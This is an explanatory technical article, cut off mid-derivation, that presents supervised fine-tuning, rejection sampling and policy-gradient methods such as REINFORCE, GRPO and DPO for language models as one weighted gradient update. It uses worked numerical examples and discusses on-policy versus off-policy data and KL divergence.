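# Supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and policy gradients as one weighted update, and the effect of on-policy and off-policy data

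## What do supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and policy gradients do to a language model?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), rejection-sampling fine-tuning and policy-gradient reinforcement learning are methods of post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a language model to a purpose after pretraining it on large amounts of text. SFT trains the model to imitate responses that someone supplies. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model generates responses and then trains on the ones that a checker accepts. Policy-gradient methods also use the model's own responses, but a numerical reward sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each one. All three methods add up gradients of token log-probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, and they differ in the weights and in who wrote the responses. Surveys and textbooks often treat them as separate subjects.

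### Tokens, logits and the probability of a response

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A user or a dataset supplies a prompt $x$, and the model continues it with a response $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. At each position the neural network computes one number for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the logit $z_v$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

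$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the response so far. A sampling program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until it draws an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

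Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for such a process. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, match the two: the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is a policy, written $\pi$. Since a response is a chain of such choices, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its log-probability is their sum:

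$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1 and log-probability −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. Sums are also easier to compute with. A thousand tokens with probability 0.9 each have a combined probability of about $10^{-46}$ and a log-probability of about −105.

The network can score any text in this way, including text it did not generate. SFT depends on this because its training responses usually come from another source. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that the network has to sample a response one token at a time, but can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing response in a single pass.

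### One training step of each method

In a step of SFT, the training program takes a batch of prompts together with responses that people wrote or another model generated. Whoever assembled the dataset judged the responses beforehand, and the program doesn't score them again, so *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the curated dataset as an implicit reward. The program computes the gradient of each response's log-probability, meaning its derivative with respect to every parameter, and moves the parameters a small distance along it to make the responses more likely. The update uses every token of every response, including the tokens of any wrong answers in the dataset.

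The other two methods follow a loop that *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) reduces to four steps: pick some prompts, let the model generate responses, have an outside source label them good or bad, and fine-tune the model on the labeled responses. The outside source may be a crowd worker, but for mathematics and programming it is more often a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests.

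Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples responses from a model, discards the incorrect ones, and trains on the correct ones with SFT. If none of the sampled responses to a prompt is correct, that prompt contributes nothing. A fixed copy of the model can generate all the responses before training starts, or the model can generate new ones as it changes.

A policy-gradient step keeps all the responses and multiplies each one's gradient by its reward or by its advantage, which is the reward minus a reference value called the baseline. The step makes responses with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2025) describes the usual setup for checkable answers, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a correct response earns +1, an incorrect one earns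 −1, and all tokens in a response share its reward. The reward therefore doesn't indicate which line of a failed proof contained the mistake.

The usual policy-gradient method for such tasks is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second trained network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of response $i$ is

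$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, and correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. When all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt gives no signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a variant of GRPO, filters out such groups. It attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model after SFT, which raised the model's accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks by 4.2 to 6.4 percentage points when it reasoned in words without tools.

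### What happens to one token

All three methods need the gradient of a token's log-probability. Let $a$ be the token that stands in the response. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log \pi(a) = z_a - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to a logit $z_v$ is 1 if $v$ is the token $a$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second is $e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is the softmax again. So

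$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = a] - \pi(v)$$

*Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) gives the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits as a vector with a one at the sampled token and zeros elsewhere, minus the model's probabilities. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) multiplies this difference by the advantage to get the policy gradient with respect to each logit.

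Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the token in the response is B. The table shows the gradient and the probabilities after adding the full gradient to the logits or subtracting it from them. Steps in real training are far smaller.

| Token | Before | Gradient | After raising B | After lowering B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | −0.5 | 0.283 | 0.677 |
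| B | 0.300 | +0.7 | 0.564 | 0.122 |
| C | 0.200 | −0.2 | 0.153 | 0.201 |

Raising B's probability lowers the probabilities of A and C, and A, the more probable of the two, falls further. When B's probability is lowered instead, nearly all of the freed probability goes to A, and C hardly changes. Zhu and colleagues derive the same pattern: rewarding a token pushes all other logits down, and penalising it pushes them up in proportion to their current probabilities. (Their loss uses the sampled token's probability where SFT uses its logarithm, so their formula has that probability as an extra factor.) A penalty therefore moves probability mainly to the other tokens that the model already rated most probable.

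A step towards one token lowers the logit of every other token and their total probability, but the probability of an individual token among them can still rise. Suppose A has probability 0.98 and B and C have 0.01 each. A full step towards B lowers A's logit by 0.98 and C's by only 0.01, so C's probability rises to about 0.024.

The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus the token's probability. It is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99, and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. A response with many improbable tokens therefore produces large gradients at the logits. The chain rule converts these into gradients for the parameters. Because the model uses the same parameters in every context, an update on one prompt also shifts the probabilities on others.

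### REINFORCE

SFT has a text to imitate. A policy gradient has only a reward, and what it should increase is the expected reward, the average over every response that the model might give:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

No computer can list all the responses, and no derivative passes through a checker that outputs 0 or 1. Differentiating the sum term by term avoids the checker, since only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, and leaves $\sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. That expression is no longer an average over the model's responses, so sampling cannot estimate it directly. The log-derivative identity repairs this. By the chain rule, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and hence $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting gives

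$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The gradient of expected reward is the expectation of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. To estimate it, a program samples responses, multiplies each one's log-probability gradient by its reward and averages the results. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) builds up from this step to GRPO. In robotics or games, the probability of an episode also includes the reactions of the environment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that those terms do not depend on the parameters, so their gradient is zero and only the sum of token log-probability gradients remains.

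The estimator is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it is unbiased for networks of randomly firing units and named the family of algorithms REINFORCE. He also covered the case that now matters for language models, where one reward arrives at the end of a sequence of choices. He reported that learning was especially slow there because the method spreads credit or blame evenly over all earlier steps. His proof concerns the average direction of an update and, as he noted, does not guarantee that training reaches even a local maximum.

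Davis and Recht remark that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs. The SFT gradient for a prompt $x$ and output $y$ is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. REINFORCE multiplies this gradient by the reward $R$ and samples $y$ from the model being trained instead of taking it from a dataset.

### Why a baseline does no harm on the model's own responses

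Williams already allowed a baseline $b$, so that the weight becomes $R - b$. The extra term it brings in has an average of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to zero. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sampled response and the average is weighted by the model's own probabilities. If the responses come from another source, the second condition fails, and a baseline can change the direction of the update.

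In the three-token example, suppose each response is a single token and only B earns a reward of 1. Without a baseline, only samples of B contribute, and the expected gradient on the logits of A, B and C is 0.3 × (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) = (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06). With the expected reward of 0.3 as the baseline, B gets a weight of 0.7, and A and C each get −0.3. The expected gradient is the same, but the variance of a one-sample estimate, summed over the three logits, falls from 0.164 to 0.079.

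Wang and colleagues call the expected reward the optimal baseline, which is too strong. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) derives the constant that minimises the variance, an average of the rewards in which each response counts in proportion to its squared gradient:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[ R\, \lVert\nabla \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2 \right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[ \lVert\nabla \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2 \right]}$$

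In the example it is 0.38 and reduces the variance slightly further, to 0.075. Williams noted that this alternative is harder to estimate, and that simulations by Peter Dayan suggested only a slight improvement in speed over the mean.

GRPO's group mean includes the reward of the response being weighted, which breaks the first condition but has little effect. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group mean gives the same estimate as subtracting the mean of the *other* responses, which is a valid baseline, except for a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$. This factor is 7/8 for a group of eight, and it only rescales the step size. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much each prompt counts.

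### On-policy and off-policy, online and offline

The sampling policy, written $\mu$, is the policy that produced the training responses. Data are on-policy when $\mu$ is the current version of the model in training, and off-policy when the responses come from another source, such as people, another model or an earlier version of the model. Zhao and colleagues stress that the source determines which partial texts the model trains on. When the model trains on its own responses, it practises continuing partial texts that it actually produces, including those with mistakes. Responses from other sources can contain partial texts that it would seldom produce itself.

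Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training keeps generating new data. This distinction is separate from the one between on-policy and off-policy data. SFT on human answers is both offline and off-policy. If a stronger model writes responses throughout the training of a weaker one, the training is online but the data are still off-policy. One-off rejection sampling from the starting model is offline, and its data are on-policy only for the first update, because after that the model has changed and the responses come from an earlier version.

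Data described as on-policy often aren't strictly on-policy. Zhu and colleagues describe their training as on-policy, but they sampled responses to 1,024 prompts at a time and then updated the model in mini-batches of 256, so the later updates in each round used responses from a slightly older model. Wang and colleagues count responses from the previous steps as on-policy. Data can be off-policy even without this delay. Han and Hu explain that large systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token under identical parameters.

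### KL divergence

A common measure of how far apart two policies are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it averages over samples from $P$ alone. For example, if a target distribution gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C none, and the model gives all three 1/3, the divergence from the target to the model, called the forward KL, is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The divergence from the model to the target, called the reverse KL, is infinite, because the model sometimes produces C and the target never does. Estimating the forward KL takes samples from the target, whereas estimating the reverse KL takes samples from the model, so the choice of direction is tied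 to whether training uses outside responses or the model's own.

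## How can one formula describe all three?

*DeepSeekMath*, which DeepSeek released in February 2024, contains a formula that covers SFT, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and policy gradients. In the notation used so far, the direction in which a method moves the parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[ \sum_{t} \frac{1}{|y|}\, w_t \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the prompts and responses, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response $y$, and $w_t$ is the weight of token $t$, which *DeepSeekMath* calls the gradient coefficient. The formula averages the weighted gradients over the tokens of a response and then over the responses.

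Three choices define a method in this scheme: where the responses come from, who or what judges them, and how the algorithm turns the judgement into a weight. The table lists these choices for the methods described so far and for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other.

| Method | Data source | Judge | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
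| SFT | A fixed dataset from people or another model | Whoever selected the dataset | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, one-off | The model as it was before this training | Answer check | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Rejection sampling, online | The current model | Answer check | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| REINFORCE | The current model | Any reward function | $R$, or $R - b$ with a baseline |
| PPO | The current model | Reward model | $A_t$ |
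| GRPO | Groups of responses from the current model | Reward model or answer check | $A_i + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$ |
| DPO | Pairs from the model as it was before this training | Human preference or answer check | $+\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for the preferred response, $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for the other |

A reward model is a separate network that scores responses. The policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model used as a reference, and $\beta$ is a coefficient that the developer sets for each method. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the margin $m$ measures how far training has separated the two responses in a pair.

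The entries for PPO and GRPO hold for the first update after sampling, when the model is still the one that generated the responses. Later updates on the same responses also involve importance ratios and clipping. *DeepSeekMath* has no entry for REINFORCE, but REINFORCE's weight follows from the gradient of expected reward.

### Weights that vary within a response

SFT, rejection sampling and REINFORCE give every token of a response the same weight. PPO gives each token its own weight, because the advantage $A_t$ depends on a value model's estimate of the expected reward after each partial text.

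In its usual form GRPO gives all tokens of a response the same advantage $A_i$, but its second term, which comes from a penalty on the KL divergence between the model and the frozen reference, differs from token to token. If a token is less probable under the model than under the reference, the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ exceeds 1 and the term pushes the token's probability back up. With the $\beta$ of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, a token twice as probable as under the reference gets 0.04 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.02, and one a tenth as probable gets 0.04 × (10 − 1) = +0.36. The penalty therefore mainly affects tokens that training has made much less probable.

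*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of its own step and all later ones. If the three steps of a solution have normalised rewards of +1.0, +0.5 and −1.0, the tokens in those steps get advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and −1.0.

For DPO, the same paper prints a weight that depends on individual tokens. Differentiating its own DPO objective gives a different result, with one weight for the whole pair. The objective is $\log \sigma(m)$ with

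$$m = \beta \left( \frac{1}{|y^+|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^+)} - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^-)} \right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other. The derivative of $\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(-m)$, a single number for the pair. It is 0.5 at the start, when the model equals the reference, and falls to about 0.12 when $m$ reaches 2, so DPO gradually stops training on pairs that the model has learned to tell apart.

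The weights in GRPO and DPO thus depend on the model being trained as well as on the judge. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) restates the formula with the weight as an explicit function of the reward source, the reference policy and the current policy.

### Dividing by the length of the response

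The factor $1/|y|$ gives every response the same total weight, however long it is. With $w = 1$, each token has weight 0.01 in a 100-token response and 0.001 in a 1,000-token response. Without the factor, every token would have the same weight, so the longer response would have ten times the total weight of the shorter one.

When the model trains on its own responses, dividing by length also changes the training objective. The log-derivative identity works for any fixed function of the response, so an update with weight $R/|y|$ follows the gradient of the expected reward per token. A correct answer of 100 tokens then counts ten times as much as one of 1,000 tokens, so training favours short correct answers. The effect reverses for negative weights. An incorrect response with a GRPO advantage of −0.58 gets −0.0058 per token at 100 tokens but only −0.00058 at 1,000, so among incorrect responses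 training favours the long ones. The original form of REINFORCE sums over the tokens and has neither effect.

Other papers normalise differently. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) divides the SFT loss by the total number of response tokens in the batch, so every token counts equally. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a mixture of fixed texts and the model's own responses.

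Rejection sampling can average over all the sampled responses or only over those that pass the check. *DeepSeekMath* averages over all samples, including those with weight 0, so if only a tenth of the responses are correct, the update shrinks to about a tenth. *WHALE* (2026), which uses online rejection sampling, normalises over only the tokens of the accepted responses, so its updates don't shrink in this way when most samples fail.

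### An example with four answers

Suppose a model answers a question with a single token and has four possible answers. A and B are correct (they might be "0.5" and "½"), and C and D are wrong. The model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20, so the pass rate $p$ is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40.

Sampling an answer $u$ with weight $w_u$ changes the logit of answer $v$ in proportion to $w_u(\mathbf{1}[v=u] - \pi(v))$. Averaged over the model's own samples, the push on the logit of $v$ is

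$$\sum_u \pi(u)\, w_u \left(\mathbf{1}[v=u] - \pi(v)\right) = \pi(v)\,(w_v - \bar{w})$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight. For REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, the average weight is 0.40, and the push on A is 0.30 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.18. The table gives the expected pushes for four methods.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
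| REINFORCE | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| On-policy rejection sampling, averaged over the kept answers | +0.45 | +0.15 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| GRPO, idealised | +0.37 | +0.12 | −0.33 | −0.16 |
| SFT on demonstrations that always give B | −0.30 | +0.90 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

The idealised GRPO has a very large group and no KL penalty. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.60} = 0.49$, so the advantages are $(1 - 0.40)/0.49 = 1.22$ for a correct answer and $-0.40/0.49 = -0.82$ for a wrong one.

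REINFORCE, on-policy rejection sampling and GRPO update the model in exactly the same direction. The rejection sampling update is 2.5 times as large as the REINFORCE update, and the GRPO update is about twice as large. If rejection sampling averages over all the answers instead of only the kept ones, its update equals that of REINFORCE, because the weights are then identical.

For a single question, the GRPO and rejection sampling updates have the same average direction, even though GRPO gives C and D negative weights and rejection sampling leaves them out. Probabilities sum to one, so raising those of A and B lowers those of C and D anyway. GRPO's explicit penalties affect the size and noise of the update.

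The agreement extends from the logits to all the network's parameters. For a question with pass rate $p$, REINFORCE follows $\nabla p$, rejection sampling over the kept answers follows $\nabla p / p$, and idealised GRPO follows $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. These differ only by a positive factor. The factor depends on $p$, so the three methods can give different update directions on a batch of questions with different pass rates. Davis and Recht show that each method performs gradient ascent on a different increasing function of the pass rate.

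Song and colleagues calculate the expected push when a program draws $N$ answers and averages over the correct ones. It has the same direction as with unlimited samples but is multiplied by $1 - (1-p)^N$, the probability that at least one answer is correct. With eight answers in the example, this factor is $1 - 0.6^8$, or 0.98. With one answer it is 0.40, and the expected rejection-sampling push equals that of REINFORCE.

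SFT behaves differently because its data contain only B. It raises B's logit by 0.90, far more than the other methods do, and lowers A's logit by 0.30. A is also correct, but the SFT objective contains no information that A would earn a reward. A's probability falls too, initially by 0.03 per unit of step size.

The push of SFT is always the target distribution minus the model's current probabilities. Here SFT's target is (0, 1, 0, 0). On-policy rejection sampling has the target (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), which is the model's own distribution restricted to its correct answers. If three quarters of the demonstrations gave A and a quarter gave B, SFT would produce the same first update as on-policy rejection sampling, so the difference in the table is due entirely to which answers the dataset contains.

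### Older methods of weighted regression

Reinforcement learning researchers used weighted imitation long before it became common for language models. Peters and Schaal (2007) developed reward-weighted regression for robot control. The method samples actions from the robot's current policy, then fits a new policy to them by maximum likelihood, weighting each action by a non-negative function of its reward. Advantage-weighted regression (Peng and colleagues, 2019) uses the weight $e^{A/\tau}$, where $A$ is the advantage and the constant $\tau$ controls how much more weight better actions receive. It can also reuse stored actions from earlier policies.

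Both methods raise the log-probabilities of actions, with weights that depend on how well each action turned out. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the special case in which the weight is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses reward-weighted regression to link SFT and reinforcement learning on language models.

Unlike REINFORCE with a baseline, the regressions never use negative weights. A poor action gets a small push up and loses probability only because better actions get larger ones. In the four-answer example, weights of $e^R$ give correct answers 2.72 and wrong ones 1. Dividing by the average weight, 1.69, gives an expected push of (0.18, 0.06, −0.16, −0.08), which matches REINFORCE's to two decimals. The sizes match this closely only because of the numbers in this example, but with rewards of 0 and 1 the directions always agree.

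The methods differ after the first step. A regression fits the policy to its weighted sample, possibly over many steps, before collecting new actions, whereas a strict policy gradient takes one small step and samples again.

### The Unified Policy Gradient Estimator

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, split the weight into several factors. They call the result the Unified Policy Gradient Estimator:

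$$\text{grad} = \mathbf{1}_{\text{stable}} \; \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{den}}} \; \hat{A} \; \nabla \pi_\theta$$

The stabilisation mask $\mathbf{1}_{\text{stable}}$ is 1 for most tokens and 0 for tokens whose gradient the algorithm discards, as PPO does when it clips. The reference-policy denominator $\pi_{\text{den}}$ is a probability that the algorithm divides by. Lv and colleagues write it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but it is not the frozen model in GRPO's KL penalty. The advantage estimate $\hat{A}$ measures how good the response was. The likelihood gradient $\nabla \pi_\theta$ is the gradient of the probability itself, whereas *DeepSeekMath* uses the gradient of its logarithm.

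Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the estimator turns into the earlier formula with the weight

$$w = \mathbf{1}_{\text{stable}} \; \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{den}}} \; \hat{A}$$

For SFT and REINFORCE, the denominator is $\pi_\theta$, so the fraction equals 1 and the weight is just the advantage. The advantage is 1 for SFT and, in the version of REINFORCE that Lv and colleagues consider, +1 or −1. Their remark that dividing by $\pi_\theta$ gives improbable tokens more weight is true relative to $\nabla \pi_\theta$, but in the log-probability form the division cancels and improbable tokens get the same weight as probable ones.

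For PPO and GRPO, the denominator is the probability under the older version of the model that generated the response. The fraction is then the importance ratio, which equals 1 until the model changes. Some methods train on demonstrations with a policy-gradient loss and set the denominator to 1, because the demonstrations' probability under the policy that produced them is unknown. The weight becomes $\pi_\theta \hat{A}$, so a token with probability 0.01 gets a hundredth of the weight that SFT would give it for the same advantage. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that setting the denominator to 1 introduces considerable bias.

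They derive the estimator from a single objective. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution of the demonstrations and $\lambda \ge 0$ a coefficient. The objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the demonstrations:

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The gradient of the expected reward is the REINFORCE gradient. The penalty is a forward KL divergence, the average over demonstrations of $\log \pi_D - \log \pi_\theta$, and only the second logarithm depends on the parameters. Hence

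$$\nabla J_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)]$$

The second term is the SFT gradient times $\lambda$. The two averages run over different distributions, but both can become plain sums over all responses:

$$\nabla J_\lambda = \sum_y \left( R(y) + \lambda \frac{\pi_D(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} \right) \nabla \pi_\theta(y)$$

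Multiplying and dividing each term by the probability $s(y)$ of the response under some sampling policy $s$ makes the sum an average over samples from $s$:

$$\nabla J_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim s}\left[ \frac{1}{s(y)} \left( R(y) + \lambda \frac{\pi_D(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} \right) \nabla \pi_\theta(y) \right]$$

The sampling policy $s$ is now the denominator, and the bracket is the advantage, which has one part from the reward and one from the demonstrations. The step is valid only if $s$ gives a positive probability to every response that contributes to the sum. A dataset that contains only response B fails this condition for the reward term, because it has no information about the reward A would have received.

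In the four-answer example with $\lambda = 1$, the demonstrations add 1/0.10 = 10 to B's advantage and nothing to the other answers' advantages. If the program samples from the model, it draws B one time in ten and gives it this extra weight of 10. On average, this reproduces the SFT push of (−0.30, 0.90, −0.40, −0.20).

The paper's summary table is less precise than its derivation. It lists SFT with the denominator $\pi_\theta$ and an advantage of 1, but the estimator averages over samples from the denominator policy. If we took the table literally, SFT would train on the model's own unfiltered responses, all with weight 1, and the average update would be zero by the baseline identity. The formula gives the correct SFT update only if the samples are demonstrations, so that $s = \pi_D$. The factor $\pi_D$ then cancels and leaves $\lambda \nabla \log \pi_\theta$.

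The mask does not follow from the objective either. Lv and colleagues add it as a factor at the end. Discarding terms from an average changes the average unless those terms cancel, so the mask can change the target objective. Lv and colleagues state that it does not, but they later list masks among the sources of bias.

### What the shared form leaves open

The formula excludes very little. If the weight for each possible next token can be anything, the formula can produce any change in the logits that affects the probabilities. So the fact that SFT and GRPO both fit it is weak evidence that they do the same thing. The choice of data source and weight determines how a method behaves.

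Researchers have interpreted the formula in two opposite ways, both algebraically valid. *DeepSeekMath* treats SFT and rejection sampling as simplified reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues treat reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 as maximum-likelihood training, the method used in SFT and pretraining, on a dataset that the model keeps rewriting. In their software, a training example is a list of tokens, each with a non-negative weight. The weight is 1 for each token of a demonstration, 0 for each token of the prompt, and 1 divided by the measured pass rate for each token of a correct sampled response.

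As *TMS* (2026) points out, the target of SFT stays fixed while the model changes, whereas in on-policy reinforcement learning the distribution of responses changes with the model. The formula writes $\mathcal{D}$ under the expectation in both cases. Suppose the model in the four-answer example takes one full step of on-policy rejection sampling. The probabilities become 0.46, 0.11, 0.26 and 0.16. A's share of the probability on correct answers has grown from 75% to 80%, so the next target is (0.80, 0.20, 0, 0) and the next push is (0.34, 0.08, −0.26, −0.16).

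Under one-off rejection sampling, the target would have stayed at (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), and the next push would be (0.29, 0.14, −0.26, −0.16). The two runs use the same weights throughout and make the same first update, but then they diverge. Training on fixed data settles at three parts A to one part B, while training on on-policy data keeps increasing A's share for as long as the model still gives wrong answers.

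*Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) notes that when the model generates its own data, most of the gradient comes from responses that are already probable. A and B earn the same reward, but REINFORCE pushes A three times as hard because the model samples A three times as often. A third correct answer with a probability of 0.001 would get a push of only about 0.0006. A fixed dataset, however, can include a rare answer in any proportion. Zhao and colleagues therefore group methods by the source of the responses, and argue that comparing objectives by their form overlooks which behaviours a method can introduce.

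Lv and colleagues make a stronger claim, that SFT and reinforcement learning optimise one common objective and that a model can train on both "without intrinsic conflict". The derivation doesn't fully support this, because the common objective is a sum of two terms. REINFORCE follows the gradient of the first term and SFT follows the gradient of the second, and these gradients can point in opposite directions.

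SFT can conflict with REINFORCE even when every demonstration is correct, as a variation of the four-answer example shows. Let the probabilities be 0.80, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, so the model is right 85% of the time and usually answers A. SFT on the other correct answer, B, pushes the logits by (−0.80, 0.95, −0.10, −0.05). A step of a tenth of that size lowers the pass rate from 85% to 84.2%, because A loses more probability than B gains, and C and D gain the difference. The inner product of the SFT and REINFORCE gradients is −0.078, so they point in opposing directions. For any $\lambda$ below about 0.05, the SFT step also lowers $J_\lambda$, the common objective from which Lv and colleagues derive it.

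Their claim is defensible for the end point of training. If all demonstrations are correct and the model imitates them perfectly, it also earns the maximum reward, and neither term changes the model further. In the example, continued SFT eventually makes the model answer B every time, with a pass rate of 100%. The conflict arises before the model reaches that point, which is when training on a limited budget takes place. It can also persist to the end if some demonstrations are wrong or the model is too small to reproduce them. Lv and colleagues' own algorithm, Hybrid Post-Training, uses either SFT or reinforcement learning for each question, but not both, depending on the model's pass rate.

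It is harder to establish how strongly the two gradients conflict in real models. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with SFT and with RLVR on the same dataset and compared how the parameters changed. SFT moved the model about 30 times as far as RLVR did. The two changes had opposite signs for 44.91% of the parameters, which they interpret as severe interference. They also report a gradient conflict ratio close to 0.5 when they trained on both objectives together.

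Two unrelated directions, however, would also disagree in sign on about half of the parameters. The figures therefore suggest that SFT and RLVR changed the model in largely unrelated ways, rather than in opposite or shared directions. Yuan and colleagues add that the conflict falls to 7.1% when they compare only the largest tenth of each set of changes. Most of that drop comes from the procedure, because it sets the other SFT changes to zero and a change of zero cannot have the opposite sign.

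## Why does supervised fine-tuning minimise a KL divergence, and what do the others minimise?

A weight describes a single update, but the result of many updates depends on the method's target distribution and on how its loss measures the distance between the model and that target. SFT minimises the forward KL from the data to the model. Rejection sampling also minimises a forward KL, but its target is the distribution of the model's own correct responses. Reward maximisation with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL to a reweighted version of the initial model.

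### The SFT loss is a forward KL plus a constant

Let $\pi_D(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the data gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The SFT loss for that prompt is the average negative log-probability of the responses under the model:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_y \pi_D(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y \pi_D \log \pi_D$ gives

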